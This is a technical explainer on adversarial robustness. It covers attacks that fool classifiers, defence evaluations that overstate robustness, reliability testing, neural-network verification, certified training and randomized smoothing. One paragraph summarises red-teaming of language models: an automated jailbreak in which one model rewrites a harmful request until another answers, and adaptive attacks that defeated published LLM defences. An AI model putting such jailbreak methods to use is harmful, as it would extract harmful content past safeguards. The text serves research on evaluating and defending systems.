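A small change to the toy sign reader shows how an attack can fail even when a classifier is easy to fool. Suppose the supplier rounds redness to the nearest ten before comparing it with the threshold of 54. An object of redness 57 is rounded to 60 and counts as a stop sign. If a sticker lowers its redness to 54, the rounded value is 50 and the object counts as something else, so a change of 3 is enough to fool the classifier. But a very small change in redness doesn't affect the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows the gradient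 never changes the redness. The supplier might report that the attack failed on every sign and wrongly conclude that rounding makes the classifier robust.

Researchers have made this mistake repeatedly with real defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven of them depended on making the gradient useless, often unintentionally. The paper's attacks worked around this and defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

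Defenders then began to design adaptive attacks against their own methods. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still defeated thirteen more published defences whose inventors had tried to evaluate them this way. An inventor has little incentive to keep looking for an attack that breaks the defence, and may also not think of it.

In 2020 Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, to make evaluation less dependent on the inventor's effort. They ran it on more than 50 published models and found lower robustness than the original papers had reported in all cases but one. It became a standard test for image classifiers. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) uses it in a comparison on CIFAR-10, with 100 steps per attack and five restarts. A common test makes results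 comparable and catches careless claims. But a fixed attack can't adapt to an unusual defence, so passing the test doesn't prove that a classifier is robust.

Much recent work on attacks concerns language models, where the problem is harder because there is no agreed list of the changes to a request that a model should withstand. Robey describes an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until another model answers it. Finding a version that worked took 34 seconds and cost about three US cents on average, across a standard set of such requests. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences for language models. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates close to zero.

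The history gives good reason to doubt that a failed attack shows robustness, especially when the defence is new and its inventor ran the test. It doesn't show that every defence will eventually be broken. Some image classifiers have kept most of their measured robustness through years of stronger attacks, which is evidence in their favour. But nobody can convert that evidence into a confidence level, as they can with 299 clean trials, because the next attack isn't drawn from a known probability distribution.

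Running one attack on randomly chosen signs supports a statistical claim about how often that attack succeeds. A low success rate is a useful minimum requirement, but an attacker could use a different attack.

A tester can also check whether the attack is working. If the allowed change is large enough to turn any picture into any other, a competent attack should always succeed. A targeted search should also do better than random noise of the same size. In the experiments of Sutton and colleagues, noise produced a shorter damaging change than the attack did on a few pictures, a sign that the attack was not finding the worst case. These checks can help detect a broken attack, but an attack that passes them may still miss damaging changes.

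Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a malicious supplier could plant weaknesses that no efficient black-box test can find.

### Sampling from operating conditions

A tester who collects signs at random from real streets measures how often the classifier fails in ordinary use, whether because of faded paint, snow, stickers already on the signs or anything else. The method works well for moderate failure rates. According to the formula for tests without failures, if the classifier reads about 300,000 signs without an error, the tester can exclude a failure rate of one in 100,000 or higher at 95% confidence.

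Testing becomes impractical when the failure rate to be ruled out is very low. Excluding a failure rate of one in a billion takes about 3 billion trials without a failure. If the requirement is one failure per billion hours, the system has to run for about 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand copies running in parallel about 340 years.

Engineers faced this problem with ordinary software long before anyone put neural networks in cars. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discussed the requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. They didn't think the figure was absurd, because with 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems. But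 they concluded that nobody could show that complex software met such a requirement.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA study from the same year, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. The expected wait for its first failure is 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years. Butler and Finelli then examined the obvious ways to shorten the test.

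One approach is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target. But bugs take longer to find as the program improves, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

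Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the estimated mean time to the next failure increased less than fourfold, while the total testing time increased almost twelvefold. The bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them helps less. A fix may also introduce a new bug, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence that it hadn't except to run the software for a long time again. Retraining a neural network raises the same problem, because it can also introduce new errors.

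Another idea is redundancy. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the system's failure probability is about one in 100 million per hour, and each version is much easier to test than a single program that reliable would be. Without independence, Butler and Finelli calculate that the hourly probability could be as high as about 1%.

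Testing can't establish that independence either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures were independent, joint failures would occur only a few times in 10 billion hours. If they actually occurred once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal one. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. There is an even more obvious reason to expect shared mistakes from neural networks trained on the same photographs.

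### When fast tests help

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time before a failure in their example drops to 1.3 years. With one input a month, it is 16 days. An emergency shutdown system might qualify, but a flight controller that handles ten inputs per second does not. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case. He worries that standards will therefore not require it, and that engineers who only follow a standard will miss chances to reduce risk.

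Testing an image classifier on 3 billion pictures is hard because the pictures must be independent and correctly labelled. A computer that classifies 10,000 pictures per second would get through them in three and a half days, but labelling them at one second each would take about 95 years of work without a break. If the people labelling them make one mistake in 10,000 pictures, the test will contain about 300,000 wrong labels, far more than the handful of real failures it is meant to detect.

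A simulator can produce pictures and labels together, which removes the labelling work. Looking back on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. But other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment and the program that judges the answers can be trusted completely. For a sign reader, the simulator must also reproduce whatever would confuse the classifier on a real street. If nobody thought to simulate wet leaves stuck to a sign, billions of runs without an error provide no information about how the classifier handles them.

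Attackers cause a different problem. A test on real streets reflects the stickers that people were putting on signs at the time. If someone later publishes a sticker design that reliably fools the classifier, the failure rate can jump even though the classifier has not changed. Running more trials beforehand would not protect against this, because nobody knew of the design then.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, while acknowledging that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. Other kinds of safety argument also have a poor record. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, a talk to fellow specialists, Strigini (2025) observed that expensive analyses claiming to show that accidents are sufficiently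 improbable "are so often wrong".

Littlewood and Strigini argue that the reliability engineers can show depends on the system, the evidence they can collect and the confidence they need. A few lines of code in a reactor's protection system, for example, differ greatly from air traffic control. Other authors sometimes cite them for a fixed limit on what can be shown, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, but Littlewood and Strigini reject this reading. They recommend designing systems from the start so that engineers can both test them statistically and prove things about them.

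## How can a computer prove that a network is robust, and where does the proof stop?

A verifier can cover a whole perturbation set, which no attack can do, because it calculates with ranges of values instead of single values.

A classifier computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. The classifier is robust at a picture if the margin stays above zero for every change in the perturbation set. To prove robustness, the verifier must find the smallest margin over the set, or at least prove that it is positive.

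Suppose a sticker can change a sign's redness by at most 5, and let x be the change divided by 5, so that x lies between −1 and 1. For one particular stop sign, a small network with two hidden neurons computes the margin

1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. At most one of the two neurons has an output above zero, so the margin equals 1.5 − |x|. Its minimum is 0.5, at x = 1 and x = −1, and no permitted sticker changes the answer. A person can see this immediately, but a verifier needs a procedure that also works for networks with thousands of neurons.

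### Bounding one layer at a time

The simplest procedure is interval bound propagation, which computes lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer. Since x lies between −1 and 1, so does each neuron's input, and each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The margin is 1.5 minus both outputs, so it is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is below zero, so it does not prove that the network is robust.

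The bound is too low because reaching it would require both neurons to output 1 at once, and x would then have to be both 1 and −1. Intervals record the range of each neuron but not how the neurons depend on each other. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

Still, −0.5 is a correct lower bound. Interval bounds always contain the true values, so a positive lower bound proves robustness, which makes the method sound. It is incomplete because it can fail to prove that a robust input is robust, as it does here. If the constant were 0.9 instead of 1.5, the interval bound would be −1.1, and a sticker with x = 1 would change the answer. A negative bound alone therefore doesn't show whether an input is robust. Verifiers usually run an attack as well, because finding a change that alters the answer proves that the input is not robust.

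Splitting the range at x = 0 fixes the proof. For x between 0 and 1, the second neuron's input is never positive, so its output is exactly 0 and the margin is at least 1.5 − 1 − 0 = 0.5. The same argument works for the other half, so the margin is positive for every permitted sticker.

A tighter method needs no split. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, give the standard formulas for it. Suppose a neuron's input s can range from a negative number l to a positive number u. On a graph, its output t follows a bent line, flat up to zero and rising after that. The triangle relaxation replaces this line with the triangle around it:

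t ≥ 0, t ≥ s, and t ≤ u · (s − l)/(u − l).

In the example, the first neuron's output is at most (x + 1)/2 and the second's is at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1 for every x, so the margin is at least 0.5, which is the true minimum. The triangle method succeeds because its bounds still depend on x, and the x terms cancel.

The method is sound because every output a neuron can produce lies inside its triangle, and adding impossible outputs can lower the minimum but never raise it. All the conditions are linear, so linear programming, a standard optimization method, can find the minimum efficiently. Faster verifiers use straight-line bounds on each neuron instead of solving the full program.

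An incomplete verifier's failures depend on its method, so a second verifier can certify inputs that the first one misses. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, tested this on a network that classifies handwritten digits. Their tighter verifier, which sometimes failed to finish its calculation, certified 22% of the digits in 156 minutes on its own. When they ran a faster verifier first and used the tighter one only for the remaining digits, they certified 36% in 72 minutes. At most 48% of the digits could be robust, so the true figure was between 36% and 48%.

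### Branch and bound

The triangle relaxation is not always exact. Suppose a sticker can also change the sign's brightness, by an amount y between −1 and 1, and the margin is

2.5 − ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x − y).

If both neurons have positive inputs, their outputs add up to 2x, which is at most 2. If only one does, its output is at most 2. The true minimum is therefore 0.5 again. Intervals give −1.5 because they allow both neurons to output 2 at once, although each can reach 2 only separately. The triangles give −0.5 because, at x = 1 and y = 0, they allow both neurons to output 1.5 when the actual outputs are 1.

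Branch and bound splits the problem wherever the bound is too weak. It picks a neuron whose input may be positive or negative and treats the two cases separately:

- If x + y is at most 0, the first neuron outputs 0. The triangle for the second neuron then gives a margin of at least 0.5, so this case is finished.
- If x + y is at least 0, the first neuron outputs exactly x + y, but the triangle for the second still gives −0.5. The verifier splits this case again, by the sign of x − y. Both neurons are then linear in each part, and the minimum is 0.5 in each.

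Three cases are enough for this proof. The procedure is complete for ReLU networks because a network is linear wherever every neuron's input keeps the same sign, so linear programming finds the exact minimum there. But n neurons whose inputs can change sign may lead to 2^n cases, which is about 2 × 10^90 for 300 neurons.

Branch and bound is practical only because a good bound can settle a whole group of cases at once, as it did for x + y below zero. Neurons whose inputs keep one sign throughout the perturbation set need no split. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools combine this kind of splitting with fast linear bounds computed on graphics processors.

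### Why complete verifiers can't always be fast

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect, no sound and complete verifier runs in time polynomial in network size on every network.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows where the difficulty comes from with a construction that starts from an NP-hard problem. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the letters makes m clauses, such as "A or B or not C", all true. Soltanalian turns the clauses into a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each letter and four neurons for each clause. Three of the neurons each add 1/3 if their part of the clause is true, and the fourth subtracts the excess if more than one part is true. Each true clause therefore adds exactly 1/3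 to the network's output, and each false clause adds nothing. Inputs between 0 and 1 never give a higher output than the same inputs rounded to 0 or 1.

So the output can reach m/3 only if all the clauses can be true together. With 30 clauses, the maximum is 10 if they can and at most 9 2/3 if they can't. A verifier that could always quickly prove or refute "the output stays below 9.8" would also quickly determine whether the clauses can all be true together.

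These networks have very special weights, but Soltanalian's theorem shows that they remain hard to verify after random noise of one particular size is added. In some other areas of optimization, random noise does make hard problems easy. The theorem covers weights and biases that start between −1 and 1, each with independent noise of standard deviation 2^(−11), or about 0.0005.

The proof uses sets of clauses for which either all can be true at once or at least a tenth must be false. Telling these two kinds apart is also NP-hard. The maximum output is then either m/3 or at most 0.3m, so the gap is at least m/30. The combined effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but the probability that it is large enough to close the gap and change the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8). So no sound and complete verifier has a polynomial expected running time on every noisy network of this kind,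 unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP.

Noise of 0.0005 is small, and the theorem does not settle whether larger noise would help. Soltanalian also states that the result does not show that typical trained networks are hard.

### Why fast relaxations can't always succeed

A verifier that never splits can stay fast, but it will fail to prove some true properties. Many verifiers relax each neuron separately, and Salman and colleagues described a limit on these in 2019. For given bounds on the neurons' inputs, none of them can prove a tighter bound than the linear program that uses a triangle for every neuron. In the example with redness and brightness, they can't prove a lower bound above −0.5, although the true minimum is 0.5. Salman and colleagues also solved the linear program exactly for trained image classifiers, but this closed little of the gap between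 the robustness that earlier verifiers had proved and the robustness that attacks had failed to disprove.

Relaxing several neurons together sometimes gets past this barrier. The absolute values of x + y and x − y add up to at most 2, so the two neurons' outputs do too. A relaxation that includes this joint condition proves the margin of 0.5 without a split.

But Mao, Zhang and Vechev have since proved that joint relaxations also have a barrier. The network with redness alone shows why. Its two neurons output (1, 0) when x = 1 and (0, 1) when x = −1. These relaxations describe the possible outputs by a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. The set therefore contains (½, ½), which no sticker can produce.

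Suppose a further layer calculates the smaller of the two outputs, a and b, as a − ReLU(a − b). The true result is always 0, but the impossible point gives ½. If the margin is 0.4 minus this result, its true value is 0.4, but a relaxation that works layer by layer can't prove a lower bound above −0.1. Splitting at x = 0 solves the problem, because each half then excludes the impossible point.

Interval bounds have a stricter limit. Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved that for any network that classifies just three points, intervals fail to prove some true robustness property at those points. But earlier work had shown that ReLU networks with nearly exact interval bounds can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. So two networks can compute almost the same function even when intervals work well for only one of them.

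### How long one particular network takes

NP-hardness describes how the worst-case running time grows as networks get larger. It can't be used to predict how long a verifier will take on a particular trained network, whose weights come from training rather than from encoding a satisfiability problem.

Worst-case difficulty can be a misleading guide to how long verification takes in practice, as ACAS Xu shows. This set of 45 small networks, each with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons, advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Verifying the networks' properties originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 properties within the limit of 116 seconds each. Of these properties, 139 were true, and a deliberately simple tool that calculates linear bounds without splitting the problem into cases proved only 54 of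 them.

Two networks that compute the same function can also take different amounts of time to verify. One benchmark in the competition comes from a program called Relusplitter, which rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more neurons that can switch, which makes it harder to verify. So even an exact description of the function would not tell an engineer how long the proof will take, and in practice the engineer has to run the verifier to find out.

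### Training a network so that proofs succeed

A supplier can make a network easier to verify by training it with verification in mind. Adversarial training underestimates the worst-case loss whenever its attack misses the most damaging change. Certified training instead calculates an upper bound on the loss across every permitted change to an input, usually with intervals, and adjusts the weights to lower that bound. The bound overestimates the worst-case loss, but if it is low enough, it proves that the network is robust to those changes.

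Training on interval bounds alone restricts the network so much that it loses a lot of accuracy. Recent methods therefore minimise a weighted average of the two losses. Oddly, crude intervals work better in training than tighter relaxations. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, mention one explanation from earlier research, that tighter relaxations make the loss harder to minimise.

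Melis and colleagues first trained a network adversarially, then trained a second network with the same seven-layer architecture to imitate the first while also improving its own interval bounds. The table compares them on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. Perturbations can change every brightness value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by up to the stated amount. The attack is AutoAttack.

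| Pictures | Largest change | Accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy, certified training | Correct under attack, adversarial training | Correct under attack, certified training | Certified accuracy, certified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.4% | 98.9% | 93.8% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.7% | 79.2% | 72.4% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.6% | 53.7% | 42.0% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
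| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 46.8% | 40.1% | 33.2% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

The adversarially trained networks have no certified accuracy in the table because the verifier failed to certify any of the first ten pictures within 1,000 seconds each. If those ten were a random sample, this result would rule out only a certified accuracy of 26% or more, at 95% confidence. Still, for the smaller changes to CIFAR-10, the two networks withstand attacks about equally well, but the verifier can prove robustness for 65% of the pictures with one network and for few, if any, with the adversarially trained one.

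Certified training lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. The network with certified training for changes of up to 8/255 mislabels almost half of them, even though these changes are small, at most eight steps on the usual 255-step scale for pixel values.

Other recent results are similar. Ladner and colleagues list certified accuracies of 66.0% for CIFAR-10 with changes of 2/255 and 28.4% for TinyImageNet. For changes of 8/255, an architecture that limits how fast its output can change reaches 40.4%, higher than any of the ReLU networks that Melis and colleagues compare.

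In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned old and new methods equally carefully and found that improvement at the larger size of change has stalled. The figures of Melis and colleagues fit this, since plain interval training reaches 35.3% at 8/255, half a percentage point below their own method. Kaulen and colleagues also point out that researchers commonly choose training settings using results on the test pictures. When Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings on separate pictures, the results on CIFAR-10 were always worse. Published certified accuracies are therefore probably somewhat too high as predictions for new pictures, although each certificate remains valid.

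### When the verifier runs out of time

Certified training doesn't remove the need for branch and bound. Ladner and colleagues report that the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, was given 1,000 seconds to check each of 10,000 test pictures on each of six networks with certified training. It settled about 95% of these 60,000 cases and ran out of time on the other 2,994.

The unsettled cases can matter more than that average suggests. For CIFAR-10 with changes of 2/255, one of the six networks had a certified accuracy of 66.0%, with 6.6% of the pictures unsettled. A wider version had a certified accuracy of 60.3%, with 14.3% unsettled. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 66.0% and 72.6% for the first network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one. A buyer who compared only certified accuracies would choose the first network, but the wider one may be more robust.

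Giving a verifier more time improves its results only slowly. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying the CIFAR-10 networks they had selected from one training method, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. With a limit of 100 seconds, verification took 208 hours and produced the same ranking of trade-offs between accuracy and certification.

### The 2026 competition

In VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural-network verifiers, each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Some questions are about whether networks that classify German traffic signs give the same answer when every pixel value changes by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 steps. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

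The main track in 2026 had 3,373 questions in 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. It settled about 94% of the questions and left roughly 200 unsettled. Vibecheck, a verifier that its developers had an AI system write over two months, came second with 3,108 questions settled.

The share of questions that the best tool settled varied a good deal between benchmarks:

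| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs | Time limit per question | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| cGAN (generated images of a vehicle ahead) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 17 minutes on average | 20 of 21 |
| CORA (small image classifiers) | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 seconds | 152 of 180 |
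| CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the cGAN networks are much larger than the CIFAR-100 ones, but they have only five inputs, so a verifier can split the range of each input into small pieces, as we did at x = 0. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-100 network, halving every range once would produce 2^3072 pieces.

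These percentages do not predict how often a verifier would succeed on ordinary pictures, because the people who propose benchmarks often leave out easy questions. For CIFAR-100, they removed every picture that a fast incomplete method could certify. The hardest image benchmark like those in the table has 60 questions about the six networks with certified training, including 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 with time limits averaging six minutes, and no other tool settled more than 33.

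Some tools also made mistakes. SobolBox samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs and may report that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer acknowledges that this is unsound. It answered all 21 questions on the cGAN benchmark, but the organisers marked two answers incorrect. Even a tool based on a sound method can have bugs. Three of the 13 tools each gave more than 50 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the developer of the worst one said a last-minute programming error had contributed to its poor result.

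For more complicated kinds of network, the benchmarks use much smaller versions than engineers would normally deploy. The two image transformers in the competition have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and they classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The object detector is based on the well-known YOLOv2 system, but the α,β-CROWN team replaced its main part with a much smaller network to simplify verification, so a proof about the smaller detector does not carry over to the original.

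## What can be guaranteed by building robustness into the classifier?

A supplier that doesn't want to rely on a verifier can choose a design whose answers come with certificates. Randomised smoothing takes a vote over many noisy copies of each picture, and Lipschitz networks limit how fast the scores can change. Both usually measure a change by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the brightness values. A change of length 1 could move one value from black to white, or 1,000 values by about eight steps each on the usual 255-step scale.

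### A vote over noisy copies

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the guarantee that most later work on smoothing uses. The supplier starts with any classifier, called the base classifier, and adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every brightness value of a picture. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier is most likely to give such a noisy copy.

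Suppose the base classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies of a stop sign picture "stop". The copies form a cloud around the picture, and an attacker who changes the picture by δ shifts the whole cloud by δ. We don't know where the other 1% lie, so we have to assume the worst arrangement. The shift makes copies more common by the largest factor at the points farthest in the direction of δ, so the attacker gains most if the base classifier's mistakes are there. The worst base classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with "stop" on the near side and "something else" beyond it.

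Along that one direction, the noise is a single normal number. If p is the winning label's probability, the boundary is at distance σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the picture, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal function Φ. After a shift of length |δ|, the winning label still has a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ),

which stays above one half as long as |δ| is below R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. A change of length 0.5 leaves "stop" with at least 91% of the votes, and a change of length 1 leaves it with at least 63%.

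The proof holds for any base classifier, including a network of any size. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a radius larger than R from the vote shares alone, because a classifier with a flat boundary can have the same shares and change its answer just beyond R.

### Counting the votes

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the supplier has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label, then 100,000 fresh ones to find a lower bound on its probability at 99.9% confidence. If the classifier labels about 99,100 of the fresh copies "stop", the bound is 0.99 and the certified radius is 1.16. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

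The certified radius is limited even when the vote is unanimous. With 100,000 votes, the formula for tests without failures gives a lower bound of 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, on the winning class's probability, so the radius is at most 3.8σ. The limit is 1.5σ for 100 votes, 2.5σ for 1,000 and 3.2σ for 10,000. Reaching 5σ would take about 24 million unanimous votes.

The certificate is therefore statistical. For each picture, there is at most a 0.1% chance that unlucky noise produces a radius that is too large, so 10,000 pictures would produce no more than about ten such errors on average. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, argue that this makes smoothing unsuitable where a guarantee must be absolute, and that lowering the risk takes many more noisy copies. Lowering the risk takes fewer extra copies than the second point suggests. Reducing it from one in a thousand to one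 in a million lowers the largest radius that 100,000 unanimous votes can certify only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ, and doubling the number of votes restores it.

The time the votes take is a bigger obstacle. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture. They could label a picture with 100 votes in 0.15 seconds, but at the same 0.1% risk of a wrong label, the classifier abstained on 12% of unaltered pictures. With 10,000 votes, it abstained on 1%.

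An attacker can also make the classifier abstain. Near the edge of the certified radius, the winning label may have barely more than half the votes, too narrow a lead to detect with a small sample. The certificate rules out a majority for another label, but the car may still get no answer. To make this unlikely, the supplier in the example could claim a radius of 1 instead of 1.16. "Stop" would then keep at least 63% of the votes, and a vote of 1,000 copies would almost always be enough to identify it as the winner.

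### Why missed weak points don't matter

Experiments by Sutton and colleagues showed that random noise is a poor way to find damaging changes, so it seems odd that a method based on random noise can certify anything.

One reason is that smoothing uses far more noise than those tests. In a picture with 3,072 brightness values, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 28, about 24 times the certified radius of 1.16. Even in the single direction straight towards a boundary, the noise typically moves the picture by 0.5. If a flat boundary is only 0.1 away, about 42% of the copies cross it. The vote drops to 58%, which gives a certified radius of 0.1, equal to the true distance to the boundary.

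Noisy copies of a picture can still miss small pockets of inputs that the base classifier mislabels. Suppose only one noisy copy in a million lands in one. An attacker who moves the picture by 1 can raise that share to at most 0.3%, which is far too small to change the majority. The smoothed classifier is therefore safe from this attack, even though nobody has found the pockets.

The base classifier has no such protection, because an attacker can move a single picture into a pocket. If a car runs the base classifier once on the original picture to save time, the certificate doesn't apply to that answer.

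### Choosing the noise

A large σ makes larger radii possible, but the noise hides more of the picture. Ordinary classifiers do badly on very noisy pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones. Later researchers put a denoiser, often a diffusion model, in front of the classifier so that they could use classifiers that had not been trained on such noise. The guarantee still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together form a new base classifier.

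Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that when the denoiser in this approach misestimates the noise, it returns an image that differs from the original in ways the classifier has not learned to handle. They therefore train the classifier on noise chosen to make these errors as damaging as possible, and report higher certified accuracy on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

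No single σ suits every picture, but if σ is chosen separately for each one, an attacker's change to the picture might alter the choice. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the certificate remains valid if σ is constant throughout the certified region. They use a second smoothed classifier to choose σ and certify that the choice won't change. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the final risk of error is the sum of the two risks. At a radius of 1, they report a certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 that is 15.7% higher, in relative terms, than with earlier methods that vary the noise. Running the classifier takes about 60% more computing than standard smoothing.

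Several recent methods are designed to use fewer votes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) mentions earlier evidence that fairly few votes can give a useful certificate, which is consistent with the limit of 1.5σ for 100 votes. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) replaces the certification votes with a single run of another model. This reduces the total from 2,000 runs to 51 in one case, but the new guarantee limits only the average error rate over many inputs, not the risk for each input, so it is weaker against an attacker who can choose which inputs to target.

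### Small changes to every pixel

The verifiers in the previous section mostly allowed every brightness value to change by up to a stated amount, ε. If all n values change by ε, the whole change has length ε√n. For ε = 8/255, this gives a length of 1.74 for a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels and 12.2 for one of 224 by 224. To certify changes of these lengths with p = 0.99, smoothing needs σ = 0.75 for the smaller picture and σ = 5.2 for the larger, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

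Using another kind of noise doesn't avoid this growth. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that any noise that guarantees robustness to such changes for every base classifier must have a variance that grows at least in proportion to n · ε² at 99% of the pixels. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) shows that, among kinds of noise drawn independently for each value, normal noise gives essentially the best possible dependence of the certificate on n.

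Blum and colleagues conclude that in large enough pictures, noise will hide the useful information. Whether it does depends on what information the classifier needs. Cohen and colleagues point out that pictures with higher resolution can withstand more noise before their content disappears. For example, a classifier could average each block of 7 by 7 pixels in the larger picture, which would shrink it to 32 by 32 and reduce the noise from 5.2 to 0.75, the level needed for the smaller picture. The outline of an octagon would survive as well as in the smaller picture, but any detail finer than a block would be lost.

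### Limiting how fast scores can change

A network is L-Lipschitz if changing any input by a distance d changes the network's list of scores by at most L · d. This bound gives a certificate without the sampling that smoothing requires.

Suppose a change to the input alters the winning label's score by a and a competitor's score by b. The margin between them falls by b − a. Since (b − a)² is at most 2(a² + b²), and a² + b² is at most (L · d)², the margin falls by at most √2 · L · d. The answer therefore can't change while d is below

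R = margin / (√2 · L).

If a traffic-sign classifier with Lipschitz constant L = 1 gives "stop" a score of 3.1 and the next label 2.4, the margin is 0.7 and the certified radius is just under 0.5. Calculating this radius requires running the network only once.

A large margin guarantees little robustness unless L is small. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 picture. An ordinary network has a margin of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 is enough to change its classification. A network with L = 1 has a certified radius of 0.24, which by the formula requires a margin of only about 0.34.

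Smoothing works in a similar way. If p(x) is the probability that the base classifier labels a noisy copy of picture x "stop", then the score Φ⁻¹(p(x)) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of length. Dividing the score by 1/σ gives Cohen and colleagues' radius. Adding noise thus produces a score with a Lipschitz limit from any base classifier, but that score can only be estimated by sampling.

### Building the layers

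Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of all the layers gives a valid L for the whole network. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input. In an ordinary network, the product can be very large. If each of 20 layers can double the size of a change, L is about a million, and a margin of 10 certifies a radius of only 0.000007. The network's true Lipschitz constant may be much smaller, since the next layer may not stretch the same changes that the previous one did.

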